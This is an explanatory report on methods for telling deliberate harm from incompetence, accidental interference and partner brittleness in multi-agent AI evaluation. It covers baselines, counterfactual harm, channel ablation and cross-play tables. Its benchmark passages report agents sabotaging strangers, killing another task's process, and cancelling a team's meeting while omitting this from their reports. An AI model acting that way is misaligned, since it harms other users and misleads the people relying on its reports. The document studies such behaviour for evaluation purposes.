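# Telling incompetence and accidental interference from deliberate harm in multi-agent AI evaluation

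## Why a co-player's losses do not show hostility

Multi-agent evaluation tests AI agents in environments that they share with other agents. The agents may be small neural networks that learned a video game by trial and error, or language models that run commands on a computer and book meeting rooms. An evaluator wants to know how well the agent under test does for itself and how it affects the other agents, called its co-players. Hostility is only one of several possible causes when co-players start to score worse after a new agent arrives.

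### How agents meet strangers

Researchers usually describe a task for one agent as a Markov decision process. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent, the probability that an action in a given state leads to each possible next state, and a reward, which is a number the agent receives at each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The version with several players is usually called a Markov game. In it, the next state depends on the actions all players take at once, and each player may have its own reward. A policy is an agent's rule for assigning a probability to each available action, given what the agent has seen and done so far. An agent's return is the total reward it collects in one episode. Because all players' actions affect the state, a co-player's return depends on every policy in the game, including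 its own.

Many game-playing agents learn by self-play, in which a team trains together and each member adapts to the rest. Such teams settle on conventions, which are arbitrary shared ways of solving a coordination problem, such as who goes first through a door. Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs, so neither knows the other's conventions. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) reports results for ten agents trained with one algorithm and ten random seeds on Overcooked, a game in which two chefs share a kitchen and a score. On the Coordination Ring layout, the agents averaged 214 points in self-play and 96 in cross-play, a drop of more than half even though the chefs have no opposed interests.

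Melting Pot, an evaluation suite from DeepMind, tests agents in such meetings. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) defines a scenario as a substrate plus a background population. The substrate is the physical part of the world, meaning the map, the objects and the rules of movement. The background population is a set of ready-made agents that the suite's developers hold back for testing. The agents being tested, called the focal population, may train in the substrate without limit, but they first meet the background population at test time and cannot learn during the test. Background agents outnumber focal agents in "visitor" scenarios and are outnumbered by them in "resident" scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes the current version, which has over 50 substrates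 and over 250 scenarios. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) applies the same design to language-model agents.

Melting Pot's main score is the average return of the focal players, the agents being tested, and excludes the background players. Leibo and colleagues suggest the background players' average return as a secondary measure, which can show "side effects" that harm the wider population but not the focal players. Evaluators use this secondary measure to check whether an agent hurts others, but it can show only that the co-players lost, not why.

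An agent's main score is no better a guide to its disposition than a co-player's losses. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) analysed a Melting Pot contest with 23 teams and estimated each entry's cooperative abilities from how its scores varied with the demands of the scenarios. Some lower-scoring entries had stronger cooperative abilities than higher-scoring ones, and the top entries tended to do well in scenarios that required no cooperation.

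### Five explanations for a low return

The simplest explanation for a co-player's losses is that the agent under test plays badly. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gave two copies of one language model ten steps to collect eight coloured balls. The copies chose simultaneously and could not exchange messages, and a ball counted only if exactly one of them picked it. With the randomness in the model's output turned off, the pairs never finished an episode. Both copies saw the same scene and picked the same ball. After each collision they revised their choice in the same way and collided again, so each copy lowered the other's score as well as its own.

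An agent can also interfere by accident even when it is competent at the task. In *MEAL* (2025), a benchmark for agents that learn a series of tasks, trained Overcooked agents often jammed in a narrow passage and stayed there until a random action or the end of the episode freed them. They had learned to cook but not to give way. This kind of interference is hard to separate from plain weakness, since weak agents do much of their damage by getting in the way. The distinction still matters when fixing the problem, because more practice at cooking will not teach an agent to give way.

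Ordinary competition can cause a co-player losses even when every agent is competent. In Commons Harvest, a Melting Pot game, each apple is worth one point to whoever eats it. An eaten apple has a 2.5% chance per step of growing back while three or more apples remain close by, 0.5% with two, 0.1% with one and no chance with none, so a patch that the players strip bare never regrows. A player alone in the orchard has no reason to take the last apple until the episode is nearly over, but when rivals are present, every player has a reason to take it before somebody else does. The co-players then lose future apples because of an agent that was only collecting points for itself.

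A co-player may also lose because it is brittle, meaning that its performance falls sharply with unfamiliar partners or situations. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) describes an AI cook whose self-play partner always brought onions from the right. A new partner who brings them from the left puts the cook in a situation it never met in training, and it may not respond sensibly. If the co-player is brittle in this way, its return will fall even when the new partner is helpful.

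The same paper has a clear case of deliberate harm. To get a varied set of agents, researchers sometimes reward a new agent for scoring well with its own team and badly with other teams. The agents find a shortcut that Sarkar and colleagues call a handshake. For example, a chef puts a plate down in an odd place, where a teammate from its own training run will pick it up but a stranger will ignore it and keep fetching onions. If the plate stays there, the chef sabotages the game. It cooks well otherwise, so it is obstructing strangers on purpose in any useful sense of the phrase. Sarkar and colleagues devised a training method to prevent this, but in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) other researchers found that it failed to prevent sabotage in their own environments.

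### What "deliberate" can mean for a learned policy

Nobody writes intentions into a neural network, and a small game-playing policy may contain nothing that resembles one, so "deliberate" has to be a claim about what the behaviour is organised to produce. Informally, a loss is deliberate if the agent's behaviour is arranged to bring it about, either for its own sake or as a step towards something else. It is a side effect if the agent would have acted the same way had its action caused the other party no loss. Formal definitions appear later, with the experiments that use them.

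In Coins, another Melting Pot game, two players collect coins in two colours, one colour for each player. Any coin earns its collector 1 point, but a coin in the other player's colour also takes 2 points from the other player. One of the background bots picks up every coin regardless of colour. Its partner's losses are a side effect, since the bot would take the same coins if they did no damage. Another bot cooperates until its partner has taken three wrong-coloured coins within 150 steps, then spends 75 steps going after the partner's coins in preference to its own. Agapiou and colleagues call this state spiteful and note that the bot hurts itself to hurt its partner, though its designers built it as a punishment, so the harm may be a deterrent rather than an end in itself. A single pick-up looks the same in both bots, and they can be told apart only by their pattern of choices over many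 coins.

Harm as a means is the form most relevant to language-model agents. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models ordinary jobs that needed a resource another running task already held. In one run, GPT-5.5 had to start a training job and found a live program using the graphics processor. It killed the program, started the job and reported only that training was running. In another, Qwen3.8-Max needed a meeting room for eight, cancelled a team's recurring meeting to get it, and left the cancellation out of its report. The agent was after the room and had no interest in the team's loss, so the harm was a means and not an end. But the agent could not take that room without cancelling the meeting, so the loss was part of its plan.

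An agent's aim is also distinct from its operator's. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) sorts harmful agents by what the person deploying them wanted. A company may tell a customer-retention agent to reduce cancellations, and the agent may discover that guilt-laden messages work and escalate to harassment, which the company never wanted. A fraudster, by contrast, may deploy an agent to run romance scams on hundreds of people. An agent's aim can also be more innocent than its operator's. For example, an agent that scrapes a website so that somebody can resell the content may itself aim only to fetch pages. The rest of this discussion concerns the agent's aim, which the operator's innocence or guilt does not settle.

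### Harm without aim, and aim without harm

A policy with no aims can still do damage. One of Melting Pot's cooking scenarios, set in a cramped kitchen, includes a bot that never moves and happens to block a supply point its partner could otherwise use. An agent trained to score well can do more damage than one that acts at random. In another cooking scenario, Agapiou and colleagues found that an agent pressing buttons at random scored higher than any trained agent, because it ended up "staying out of the way" of the skilled bots while the trained agents interfered with them.

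Hostile behaviour can also fail to cause harm. Xie and colleagues measured interference and its outcome separately. A language-model judge read the record of each run and marked whether the agent deliberately interfered with the other task. Automatic checks established whether the agent completed a takeover, meaning that it finished its own job and the other task broke down. Deliberate interference occurred in 57.1% of runs and takeover in 44.5%. The gap was widest where two programs needed the same name, port or file path. Interference occurred in 84.0% of those runs and takeover in 48.6%, which means many attempts did not end in a takeover. For locks and reservations, takeover was slightly more common than interference (54.5% against 52.5%), so some tasks broke down although the judge found no deliberate interference.

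*Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026) describes a system that generates games to draw out particular behaviours, and its scoring makes the same separation. It defines sabotage as deliberately reducing another agent's ability to achieve its objective, and it marks separately whether a model attempted sabotage, carried it out and got the intended result. Five models attempted sabotage in 43.1% of episodes on average, in games designed to tempt them. Each game begins with a statement of its norms, so that sabotage should stand out from ordinary competent play. But human reviewers often found the line ambiguous, and they also caught models misunderstanding the rules. In one game, a model mistook the number of players in a berth for a payoff and concluded that an ally had betrayed it, when another player had just entered the same berth. The model's later attempts to recruit partners followed from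 that mistake, but an evaluator who saw only those attempts could have taken them for a scheme.

This distinction is usually described in terms of capability, meaning what an agent can do, and propensity, meaning what it tends to do. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* applies these terms to multi-agent tests and warns that many tests rely on the assumption that agents pursue their goals competently. If they do not, an outcome that looks like cooperation may only reflect strategic incompetence, and it may falsely reassure whoever reads the result. Suppose an agent is disposed to block its rivals but cannot find its way to the door in time. Its co-players do fine and it passes the test. A successor with the same disposition and better navigation would do more harm.

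Evaluators can also mistake the effects of a system's disposition for incompetence. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) compared systems with similar capabilities and found that differences in propensity, such as appetite for risk, led to predictable differences in how well the systems did. Evaluators therefore can't treat a poor result as proof of low skill, or a harmless one as proof of good will.

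### Why the cause matters

Accidental collisions and deliberate interference call for different remedies. Yuan and colleagues fixed their colliding agents by changing the prompt, without altering the agents' goals. The new prompt told each agent to read its public role and the scene, work out a division of labour and take its own share. Success on their benchmark rose to 99.6%, from 71.1% when the agents tried to predict each other instead. Xie and colleagues also tried a prompt, asking agents to avoid affecting existing work on the machine. Deliberate interference fell by about 7 percentage points but still occurred in 49.9% of runs. The agents recognised the conflict about as often as before, which suggests that lack of awareness was not the main problem. Xie and colleagues recommend restricting such agents' permissions.

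When a co-player's losses come from competition, the remedy is to change the rules, for example by adding quotas or separate plots. A brittle co-player needs retraining, whatever is done with the agent under test. The worst mistake is probably to treat a deliberate obstructer as a beginner, because training it to be more skilled would make it better at obstructing.

Background rates help only a little in guessing the cause. In July 2025, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues judged in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that most risk to organisations running several agents came from insufficient capability rather than strategic deception. The ClashBench results, from more than a year later, make it less safe to assume incompetence by default. But every ClashBench case forces a conflict, so its percentages are not estimates of background rates in ordinary use.

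### The orchard

This report uses one invented example from here on. Two players gather apples in an orchard where the apples grow back. The only way in is a corridor one cell wide, so the players cannot pass each other in it. A co-player gathers an average of 20 apples per episode when alone, and 11 when paired with either Agent C or Agent D.

Agent C is clumsy. It turns round halfway down the corridor, bumps into walls, and stops at the entrance for reasons unrelated to other agents. Agent D moves well, but it steps into the corridor when the co-player approaches and stays until the co-player gives up.

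In both cases the loss is 20 − 11 = 9 apples. Running another thousand episodes would estimate the 11 more precisely but would not help separate C from D. The loss is also consistent with other explanations. A skilled and harmless picker would also eat apples that the co-player might have had, and a brittle co-player might do badly beside anybody. (The next section discusses whether 20, the score of a player alone, is the right number to subtract from.) The two agents differ in when they stand in the corridor and in what they would do if it were two cells wide, but a co-player's return doesn't record either of these.

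## Measuring what the co-player lost and how

The loss of 9 apples beside Agents C and D came from subtracting 11 from 20, the score of a co-player that has the orchard to itself. An evaluator could just as well have subtracted from a different number. Any loss is a loss compared with something, and the general formula makes the comparison explicit:

loss = (co-player's average return beside the baseline) − (co-player's average return beside the agent under test)

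The baseline is whatever replaces the agent in the comparison runs. The map, co-player and episode length stay the same. A negative loss means the agent helped the co-player.

### Choosing the baseline

Four baselines are common, and in the orchard each gives a different answer.

| What fills the slot | Co-player's apples | Loss beside C or D |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 | 9 |
| An agent that stands still | 18 | 7 |
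| An agent acting at random | 14 | 3 |
| A skilled partner | 17 | 6 |

If the baseline is an empty slot, everything the co-player loses because another agent is present counts as harm, including the apples that even a perfectly considerate picker would eat. Any agent that does its job in a game with scarce resources will therefore appear to harm its co-player. In games that need two players, this baseline understates harm instead. If one chef can reach only the onions and the other only the stove, a chef working alone scores nothing, so even a saboteur who passes a single onion seems to have helped.

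An agent that stands still takes up space but does nothing else, so it separates the effect of an agent's presence from the effect of its behaviour. The co-player's drop from 20 to 18 apples comes from having an obstacle in the orchard, and the remaining 7 apples are lost because of what C or D does. But the 18 depends on where the obstacle stands. If the evaluator puts the idle agent in the corridor, the co-player may collect almost nothing, and both C and D will look like an improvement. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), which concerns penalties used in training to discourage agents from disturbing their surroundings, notes that inaction is not always a safe policy. Doing nothing while driving on a motorway, for example, is dangerous.

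The result also depends on when the inaction starts. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) distinguishes a baseline in which the agent does nothing for the whole episode from a "stepwise" baseline, in which it does nothing starting from wherever the real agent was one step earlier. The stepwise baseline would suit Agent D poorly. Once D is in the corridor, it stands still just as the baseline does, so the comparison shows no difference for as long as D stays there. At best, it attributes the co-player's whole loss to the one step by which D entered.

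The random baseline makes both agents look nearly harmless, because a random walker also wanders into the corridor. How strict a random baseline will be is also hard to predict. The random cook in Melting Pot outscored trained agents by staying out of the way, so it would have been a demanding standard. *Collective eXplainable AI* (2021) compares ways of replacing an absent agent when scoring how much each agent contributes to its team. In one experiment, the scores differed by 73.1 reward units on average between a stand-in that did nothing and one that copied the action of a randomly chosen teammate. The idle stand-in gave more faithful scores there, because stand-ins that acted at random or copied a teammate incurred penalties unrelated to the absent agent's contribution.

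Evaluators can measure the co-player's loss by comparing how well it does with this agent to how well it does with a skilled partner. A well-meaning beginner would also cause a loss by this measure, so evaluators also need to compare the agent with harmless agents of equal skill.

A baseline can also come from a rule. *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2023) compares each agent's action in a traffic-like grid with a "Move de Rigueur", the action that local norms prescribe for it. If the rule in the orchard is to keep the corridor clear, the baseline for D is an agent that waits outside it. This works well where people agree on the rule.

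No baseline will distinguish C from D, but the choice of baseline determines whether the reported loss is 3 or 9. An evaluator should therefore choose the baselines before running the test, and preferably report the loss against more than one.

### Counterfactual harm and the dispute over defaults

Average outcomes can hide harm. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, but doctors prefer Treatment 1 because it doesn't kill anyone who would have survived untreated. Half of the patients killed by Treatment 2, or 10% of everyone treated, would have recovered without it.

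Their definition of harm compares what happened to a person with what would have happened to the same person, with the same luck, had the agent taken some default action. In simplified notation:

harm = expected value of max(0, U(default) − U(actual)), given what happened

U is the person's utility, a number measuring how well off they are. The "max" sets the harm to zero whenever the default would have been no better. Benefit is the same expression with the two utilities swapped. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the action's average utility minus the default's.

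An average loss is harm minus benefit. C's co-player collects 7 fewer apples on average than it would alongside an idle agent. That could be 7 apples of harm and no benefit, or 10 of harm and 3 of benefit if C's pointless stops at the entrance sometimes keep the co-player away from a patch long enough for it to regrow. In medicine, separating harm from benefit requires a causal model and some assumptions, because no doctor can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. An evaluator with a simulator can often rerun the same episode with the default agent in C's place.

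Choosing the default is harder. Suppose Alice keeps her golf clubs, although Bob would have been happier if she had given them to him. Most people would say that she failed to benefit Bob but did not harm him, and the definition gives the same result if the default is that she keeps the clubs. If Alice works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is that she hands them over, so keeping them harms him. Richens and colleagues leave the choice of default to whoever applies the definition.

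*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm relative to a default utility, the level of well-being a person could reasonably expect, instead of a default action. An event harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level and some alternative to the event would have caused a better outcome. Under this definition, withholding a tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters expect tips, but not in a country where they don't.

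Their main objection to default actions is that an agent who takes the default can never do harm. If a doctor prescribes the standard medicine and the patient has a rare, severe allergic reaction, the doctor has surely harmed the patient, but the harm is zero if standard treatment is the default. Richens and colleagues reply that an action is harmful only compared with something, and that the natural comparison in this case is no treatment. Richens and colleagues also offer a counterexample to default utilities. Bob has one dollar, Alice steals it, and a colleague takes pity on him and replaces it. Bob ends with as much as he had at the start, so his utility is not below the default and the theft counts as harmless, unless the default is more money than Bob ever had.

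The default action seems more practical for testing AI agents. An evaluator can replace the tested agent with a baseline agent and measure what happens. The reimbursed theft also has close parallels in games with several players, where a third agent may make up for what another took. A default utility is useful when the co-player has a definite entitlement, such as a quota of apples.

The choice of comparison can change the figures substantially. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) compare each treatment with all the alternatives, including the other treatment. Under Treatment 1, 20% of patients die, and Treatment 2 would have saved four fifths of them, so they calculate that Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients. Richens and colleagues put the same figure at zero. An evaluator who compared D with the best imaginable partner would inflate D's harm in the same way.

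Counting harmed individuals can also rank options in a circle, so that none comes out best. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) construct a tuberculosis example with six outcomes, ranked from death to a full cure. At least half of patients would do better with strong antibiotics than with none, and at least half would do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones, yet at least two thirds would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. All three options have the same average utility, 3.5. They recommend comparing averages, which cannot produce a circular ranking.

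An evaluator who ranks agents by the share of episodes in which the co-player does worse runs into the same problem. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes that share, the "harm rate", from the "harm value", the expected size of the loss. Both are worth reporting, but evaluators should rank agents by the average loss.

### Closing one channel at a time

An agent can affect its co-player in several ways. In the orchard, the two obvious ones are blocking the corridor with its body and eating apples that the co-player would have eaten. An evaluator who controls the simulator can disable one of these effects and rerun the episodes.

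To remove blocking, the evaluator lets the players walk through each other. The co-player then earns 16 apples beside C and 19 beside D, up from 11 in both cases. When the evaluator instead allows blocking but immediately replaces every apple the agent takes, the co-player earns 14 beside C and 12 beside D. Blocking therefore accounts for 5 apples of the co-player's loss beside C and 8 beside D, while the apples the agent takes account for 3 and 1. No earlier measurement distinguished the two agents.

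C's two figures add up to 8, one short of the 9 apples that the co-player loses compared with an empty slot. The empty slot is the right comparison here because an agent that neither blocks nor depletes anything is nearly equivalent to one. The missing apple can come from episodes in which C stands in the corridor and has already stripped the patch beyond it. If the evaluator only opens the corridor, the co-player walks to a bare patch, and if the evaluator only replaces the apples, the co-player can't reach them. The co-player gets that apple back only if the evaluator does both, so neither rerun's figure includes it.

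The evaluator can also count the same loss twice. Suppose the agent briefly holds up the co-player and meanwhile eats the apple the co-player was heading for. Either opening the corridor or replacing the apple would make up the loss, so the evaluator counts it under both headings. D's figures add up to exactly 9, but errors in the two directions could be cancelling out. A further set of runs with both channels closed is a useful check. If the co-player doesn't return to about 20, the evaluator has missed a third channel.

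The co-player's loss may depend partly on its own response. A more patient co-player might lose less beside D. Closing a channel can also change how everyone behaves. For example, an agent that can walk through others may reach and eat more apples.

*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) introduces a way to isolate the part of an action's effect that passes through other agents' responses. Its main example is a simulated hospital in which an AI recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis and a clinician may override it. Suppose the patient dies, and a different recommendation would probably have prevented the death. This could be because the other treatment was better, or because recommending it would have prompted the clinician to step in.

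The method compares the real episode with two variations. In the first, the AI makes the alternative recommendation, and the evaluator records what the clinician does afterwards. In the second, the AI does what it really did throughout, but the clinician takes the actions recorded in the first. Any difference between the second variation and the real episode is the effect that passed through the clinician. This effect was often large. Even when the simulated clinician trusted the AI fairly well, close to 40% of the alternative AI actions with a high chance of changing the outcome had most of their effect through the clinician.

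An evaluator could do something similar in the orchard by recording the co-player's moves in a run where D stays out of the corridor, then replaying those moves against D as it originally behaved. If the co-player still ends up with 11 apples, the loss came from D's body blocking the way. If it collects more, some of the loss came from the co-player giving up too soon.

The effects that pass through each agent alone may not add up to the effect through both together. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) measured the effect through a clinician alone and through an AI alone, and the sum differed from the joint effect by as much as 95%. They divided the joint effect with the Shapley value, a method from game theory whose shares always sum to the total. Each agent's share is the change in the result when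 that agent is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the agents.

### Why reruns should share random seeds

The effect through D's apple channel is only one apple per episode, which noise can easily hide. Simulators generate random events from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence of random draws. If the original run and the rerun share a seed, luck affects both in much the same way and largely cancels when the evaluator subtracts one result from the other.

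Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, shows that with n pairs of runs, sharing seeds lowers the variance of the estimated difference by 2/n times the covariance of the two outcomes. Suppose the co-player's return has a standard deviation of 5 apples across episodes, and the evaluator runs 100 episodes in each condition. With independent seeds, the standard error of the difference is about 0.71 apples, so a one-apple effect is barely distinguishable from chance. If shared seeds give a correlation of 0.9, the standard error falls to about 0.22 apples and the effect is easy to detect.

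A correlation that high is realistic in some simulators. Sharma compared tax policies with and without a basic income in a simulated economy, and five of the six correlations he reports were above 0.9. Treating the 44 runs as independent and pairing them by seed gave the same estimated fall in wealth inequality, 0.039 on the Gini scale, but only the paired analysis gave a confidence interval that excluded zero.

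Pairing the runs does not help if their outcomes are uncorrelated, and it makes the estimate less precise if they are negatively correlated. If the whole simulator uses one stream of random numbers, a single extra draw by one agent also shifts all the later draws, so an apple that regrew in the first run may not regrow in the second. Separate streams for the apples and for each agent prevent this.

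### When several agents share the blame

With three or more players, removing one agent at a time can give badly misleading results. Suppose two agents stand in the corridor, one behind the other, and the co-player earns 11 apples. If the evaluator removes either agent, the other still blocks the way, and the co-player still earns 11. Each agent therefore appears to cause no loss, although together they cause a loss of 9 apples.

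George, Guenov and colleagues (2026), in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, deal with this problem in a grid of robots and pedestrians. They measure blocking directly, by counting the moves open to an agent:

blocking score = (moves open if the other agent had stayed put − moves actually open) ÷ (moves open if the other agent had stayed put)

In one scene, a robot and a pedestrian both block the same two moves of a second pedestrian. Scored individually, each has zero responsibility, because the other would have blocked those moves anyway. Scoring them as a pair shows that they are responsible together, but the number of possible groups doubles with each added agent.

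A related case is harm that someone else was about to do. Richens and colleagues imagine that Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost his clubs even without Alice, so simply comparing what happened with what would have happened without her shows no harm. They therefore hold Eve's behaviour fixed at what she actually did, which was not to steal, and on that comparison Bob lost his clubs because of Alice. An evaluator can do the same by replaying the other agents' recorded moves while changing only the agent under test.

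When a group of agents has caused a loss, the evaluator may want to divide the blame among them. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) compares several ways to do this for teams that share one return. The total blame is the gap between the team's return and the best return it could have achieved. The simplest method blames each agent for the amount the team would gain if that agent alone switched to its best policy. These amounts can add up to more than the whole gap. They can also be close to zero when several agents would have to change together to improve the return, as with the two blockers in the corridor.

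The Shapley value handles the blockers better. The co-player gains nothing when the first agent leaves and 9 apples when the second leaves, whichever order they go in. Each agent's share, averaged over the two orders, is therefore 4.5 apples. But Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic found that an agent's Shapley share can rise when the agent switches to a policy that is better for the team, which makes the Shapley value a poor basis for rewards and penalties. They propose an alternative that avoids this but leaves some of the blame unassigned. They also suggest that uncertainty about the agents' policies should never raise any agent's share, which is a sensible rule for an evaluator with few episodes.

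All these scores measure how far play falls short of the best possible, so a clumsy agent and a saboteur that do equal damage to the team can get the same score.

### A route is not a motive

The co-player loses nine apples beside D, eight of them through the corridor. We would expect this of an agent that sets out to obstruct, but also of one that picks apples competently but never learned to give way, like the Overcooked agents that jammed in a narrow passage. Such an agent could produce exactly D's figures of 19 and 12.

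The apple channel is just as ambiguous. An agent that strips a patch to starve its rival takes the same apples as a merely greedy one, and the rerun with replaced apples would show the same gain in both cases.

Theories of blame usually add a condition about foresight, and Triantafyllou and colleagues show how route tracing could help apply it. In one of their hospital episodes, they suggest that the clinician should bear 73.5% of the blame for a decision, because the rest of its effect passed through the AI's later responses, which a clinician new to the system could not have been expected to predict. But somebody still has to judge what the clinician could have predicted, because the effects don't show it. An agent may also foresee a loss without wanting it.

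The reruns also keep D's policy fixed. They show how much the co-player loses because of D's moves when agents can block each other and when they can't. They were not designed to show whether D would go back to picking apples or look for another way to stop the co-player once it found that the co-player could walk through it.

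## Checking whether the co-player fails with any unfamiliar partner

Every orchard figure so far comes from a single co-player, which may adapt poorly to unfamiliar partners. If so, it might lose apples beside any stranger that moves a little oddly, not just C or D. An evaluator can check this by pairing the same co-player with other agents, and C and D with other co-players.

### Why agents that train together fail apart

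In self-play, an agent practises only the situations that its own team gets into. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* points out that this matters more in cooperative games than in competitive ones. In a competitive game, each agent gains by exploiting the other's weaknesses, so both learn to fix their own. In a cooperative game, exposing a partner's weakness lowers the shared reward, so the team learns to avoid doing so, and the weakness remains when the agent plays with an unfamiliar partner.

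Gessler and colleagues demonstrate this with a guessing game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. This lights a numbered bulb, and the number is always odd for one animal and even for the other. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal. Ten pairs learned the game in self-play and did well, but they failed when the researchers swapped partners, because each Bob had learned only the bulbs its own Alice lit. A Bob that had practised with an Alice pressing buttons at random guessed correctly with every partner. The players didn't need to agree on anything, so the failures came from brittleness alone.

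In other games, two skilled agents have incompatible conventions. To separate this cause from brittleness in unfamiliar states, Gessler and colleagues had agents practise from a wider range of states. They paired agents from different training runs, saved every tenth state the pairs reached, and started later practice episodes from those states. Each agent still practised only with its own partner, so separate teams had no chance to agree on a convention. If this practice closes the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar partners, the cause was brittleness.

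| Layout | With own partner | With strangers | With strangers, after wider practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Demo Cook Simple | 172 | 36 | 112 |
| Test Time Wide | 194 | −30 | −12 |
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 154 | −55 | −17 |

The first three layouts come from the original Overcooked, and most of the loss there was brittleness. In Coordination Ring, the agents also improved with their own partners, to 269, so a gap of 71 points remained. The last three layouts come from OvercookedV2, where some chefs can't see which recipe is required. The teams had invented private codes, such as putting a certain ingredient on the middle counter. Agents stalled completely or repeatedly delivered the wrong dish when paired with a stranger who didn't know the code. Neither chef gains from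 these failures, and nobody had trained them to fail this way, but repeatedly delivering the wrong dish looks a lot like sabotage.

Agents that adapt to their partners can still fail when those partners adapt too. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) tested agents in Task-Relay, a simulated workshop where two agents work together to make an object in one of five ways. Agents from an earlier training method averaged 87.6 on a normalised scale with partners that stuck to one way of working, but only 8.6 with partners that could adapt to several. The score fell because each agent kept making non-committal moves while it waited for the other to commit.

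Sriraman and colleagues train agents to test a partner before settling on a convention. Their agents scored about 83 with both groups. In a simpler game, where two players score by choosing matching actions over twenty rounds, these agents spent three to six rounds deviating from a partner that would never change, whereas most other agents matched it within three. In games where some conventions earned more points than others, testing lowered the agents' scores with rigid partners by up to about 5%. An evaluator who watched only the opening rounds could mistake this testing for obstruction.

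No co-player can be robust to every partner. *ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two agents that must each grab one of two objects at the same moment and succeed only if they grab different ones. No policy can do as well as possible with both a partner that always takes the first object and a partner that always takes the second. The paper's method beat six others on five of six cooperative tasks with unseen partners, but with its least compatible partner it reached only 34% to 79% of the best achievable score, depending on the task. When an evaluator calls a co-player robust, it helps to say which partners it was robust to.

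### The cross-play table

A cross-play table has a row for each co-player and a column for each agent. Each cell gives the co-player's average return when paired with that agent. Suppose the evaluator finds a second co-player for the orchard, one that waits when something blocks it and then tries again. The evaluator also includes Agent E, the skilled partner from the earlier baselines.

| Co-player's apples | Beside C | Beside D | Beside E | Average |
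|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brittle co-player | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Robust co-player | 17 | 12 | 18 | 15.7 |
| Average | 14 | 11.5 | 17.5 | 14.3 |

The table is easiest to read by comparing each cell with the one for E in the same row. The brittle co-player collects 6 fewer apples with C than with E, but the robust one collects only 1 fewer. With D, both collect 6 fewer. Most of the loss with C therefore disappears when the co-player can cope with an awkward partner, while the loss with D doesn't shrink at all.

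For larger tables, it helps to split each cell into parts:

co-player's return = overall average + agent effect + co-player effect + pairing effect

The agent effect is the column's average minus the overall average. The co-player effect is the row's average minus the overall average. The pairing effect is whatever is left over. For the brittle co-player this gives:

- beside C: 11 = 14.3 − 0.3 − 1.3 − 1.7
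- beside D: 11 = 14.3 − 2.8 − 1.3 + 0.8

The two returns of 11 looked identical when the evaluator had only one co-player, but they have different causes. The largest part of the shortfall comes from the pairing effect of −1.7 when the partner is C, and from the agent effect of −2.8 when the partner is D.

A low agent effect means that co-players do badly with this agent, whoever they are. We would expect this from an obstructer, but also from an agent that lacks skill or never learned to give way. A low co-player effect suggests that the co-player is weak or brittle, since it does badly with partners that others can work with. A low pairing effect means that both do better with other partners than with each other. This is typical of clashing conventions and of brittleness that only some partners trigger. It could also come from an agent that singles out one co-player, but detecting that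 requires a different kind of test.

These effects depend on which agents and co-players are in the table. If E were replaced by another obstructer, D's agent effect would move towards zero even though D had not changed. With only two co-players, their pairing effects beside any agent are equal and opposite (the robust co-player's is +1.7 beside C), so they can't show which co-player is unusual. Finding out requires more co-players, which should differ in more than their random seeds. Wang and colleagues used 9 to 13 test partners for each task, dropping candidates that behaved like ones they already had. Some partners came from ordinary training with varied seeds and rewards, some from a method designed to produce different partners, and some were hand-written programs.

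Sampling noise is less of a problem here. If the co-player's return has a standard deviation of 5 apples, as assumed earlier, and each cell averages 100 independent episodes, the standard error of a pairing effect in this table is about 0.3 apples. C's effect of −1.7 apples is several times as large.

Sriraman and colleagues use such tables to find conventions by grouping policies whose rows look alike, meaning that they do well and badly with the same partners. An evaluator could do the same with a large set of co-players. If C consistently did well with some groups and badly with others, a clash of conventions would be the most likely explanation.

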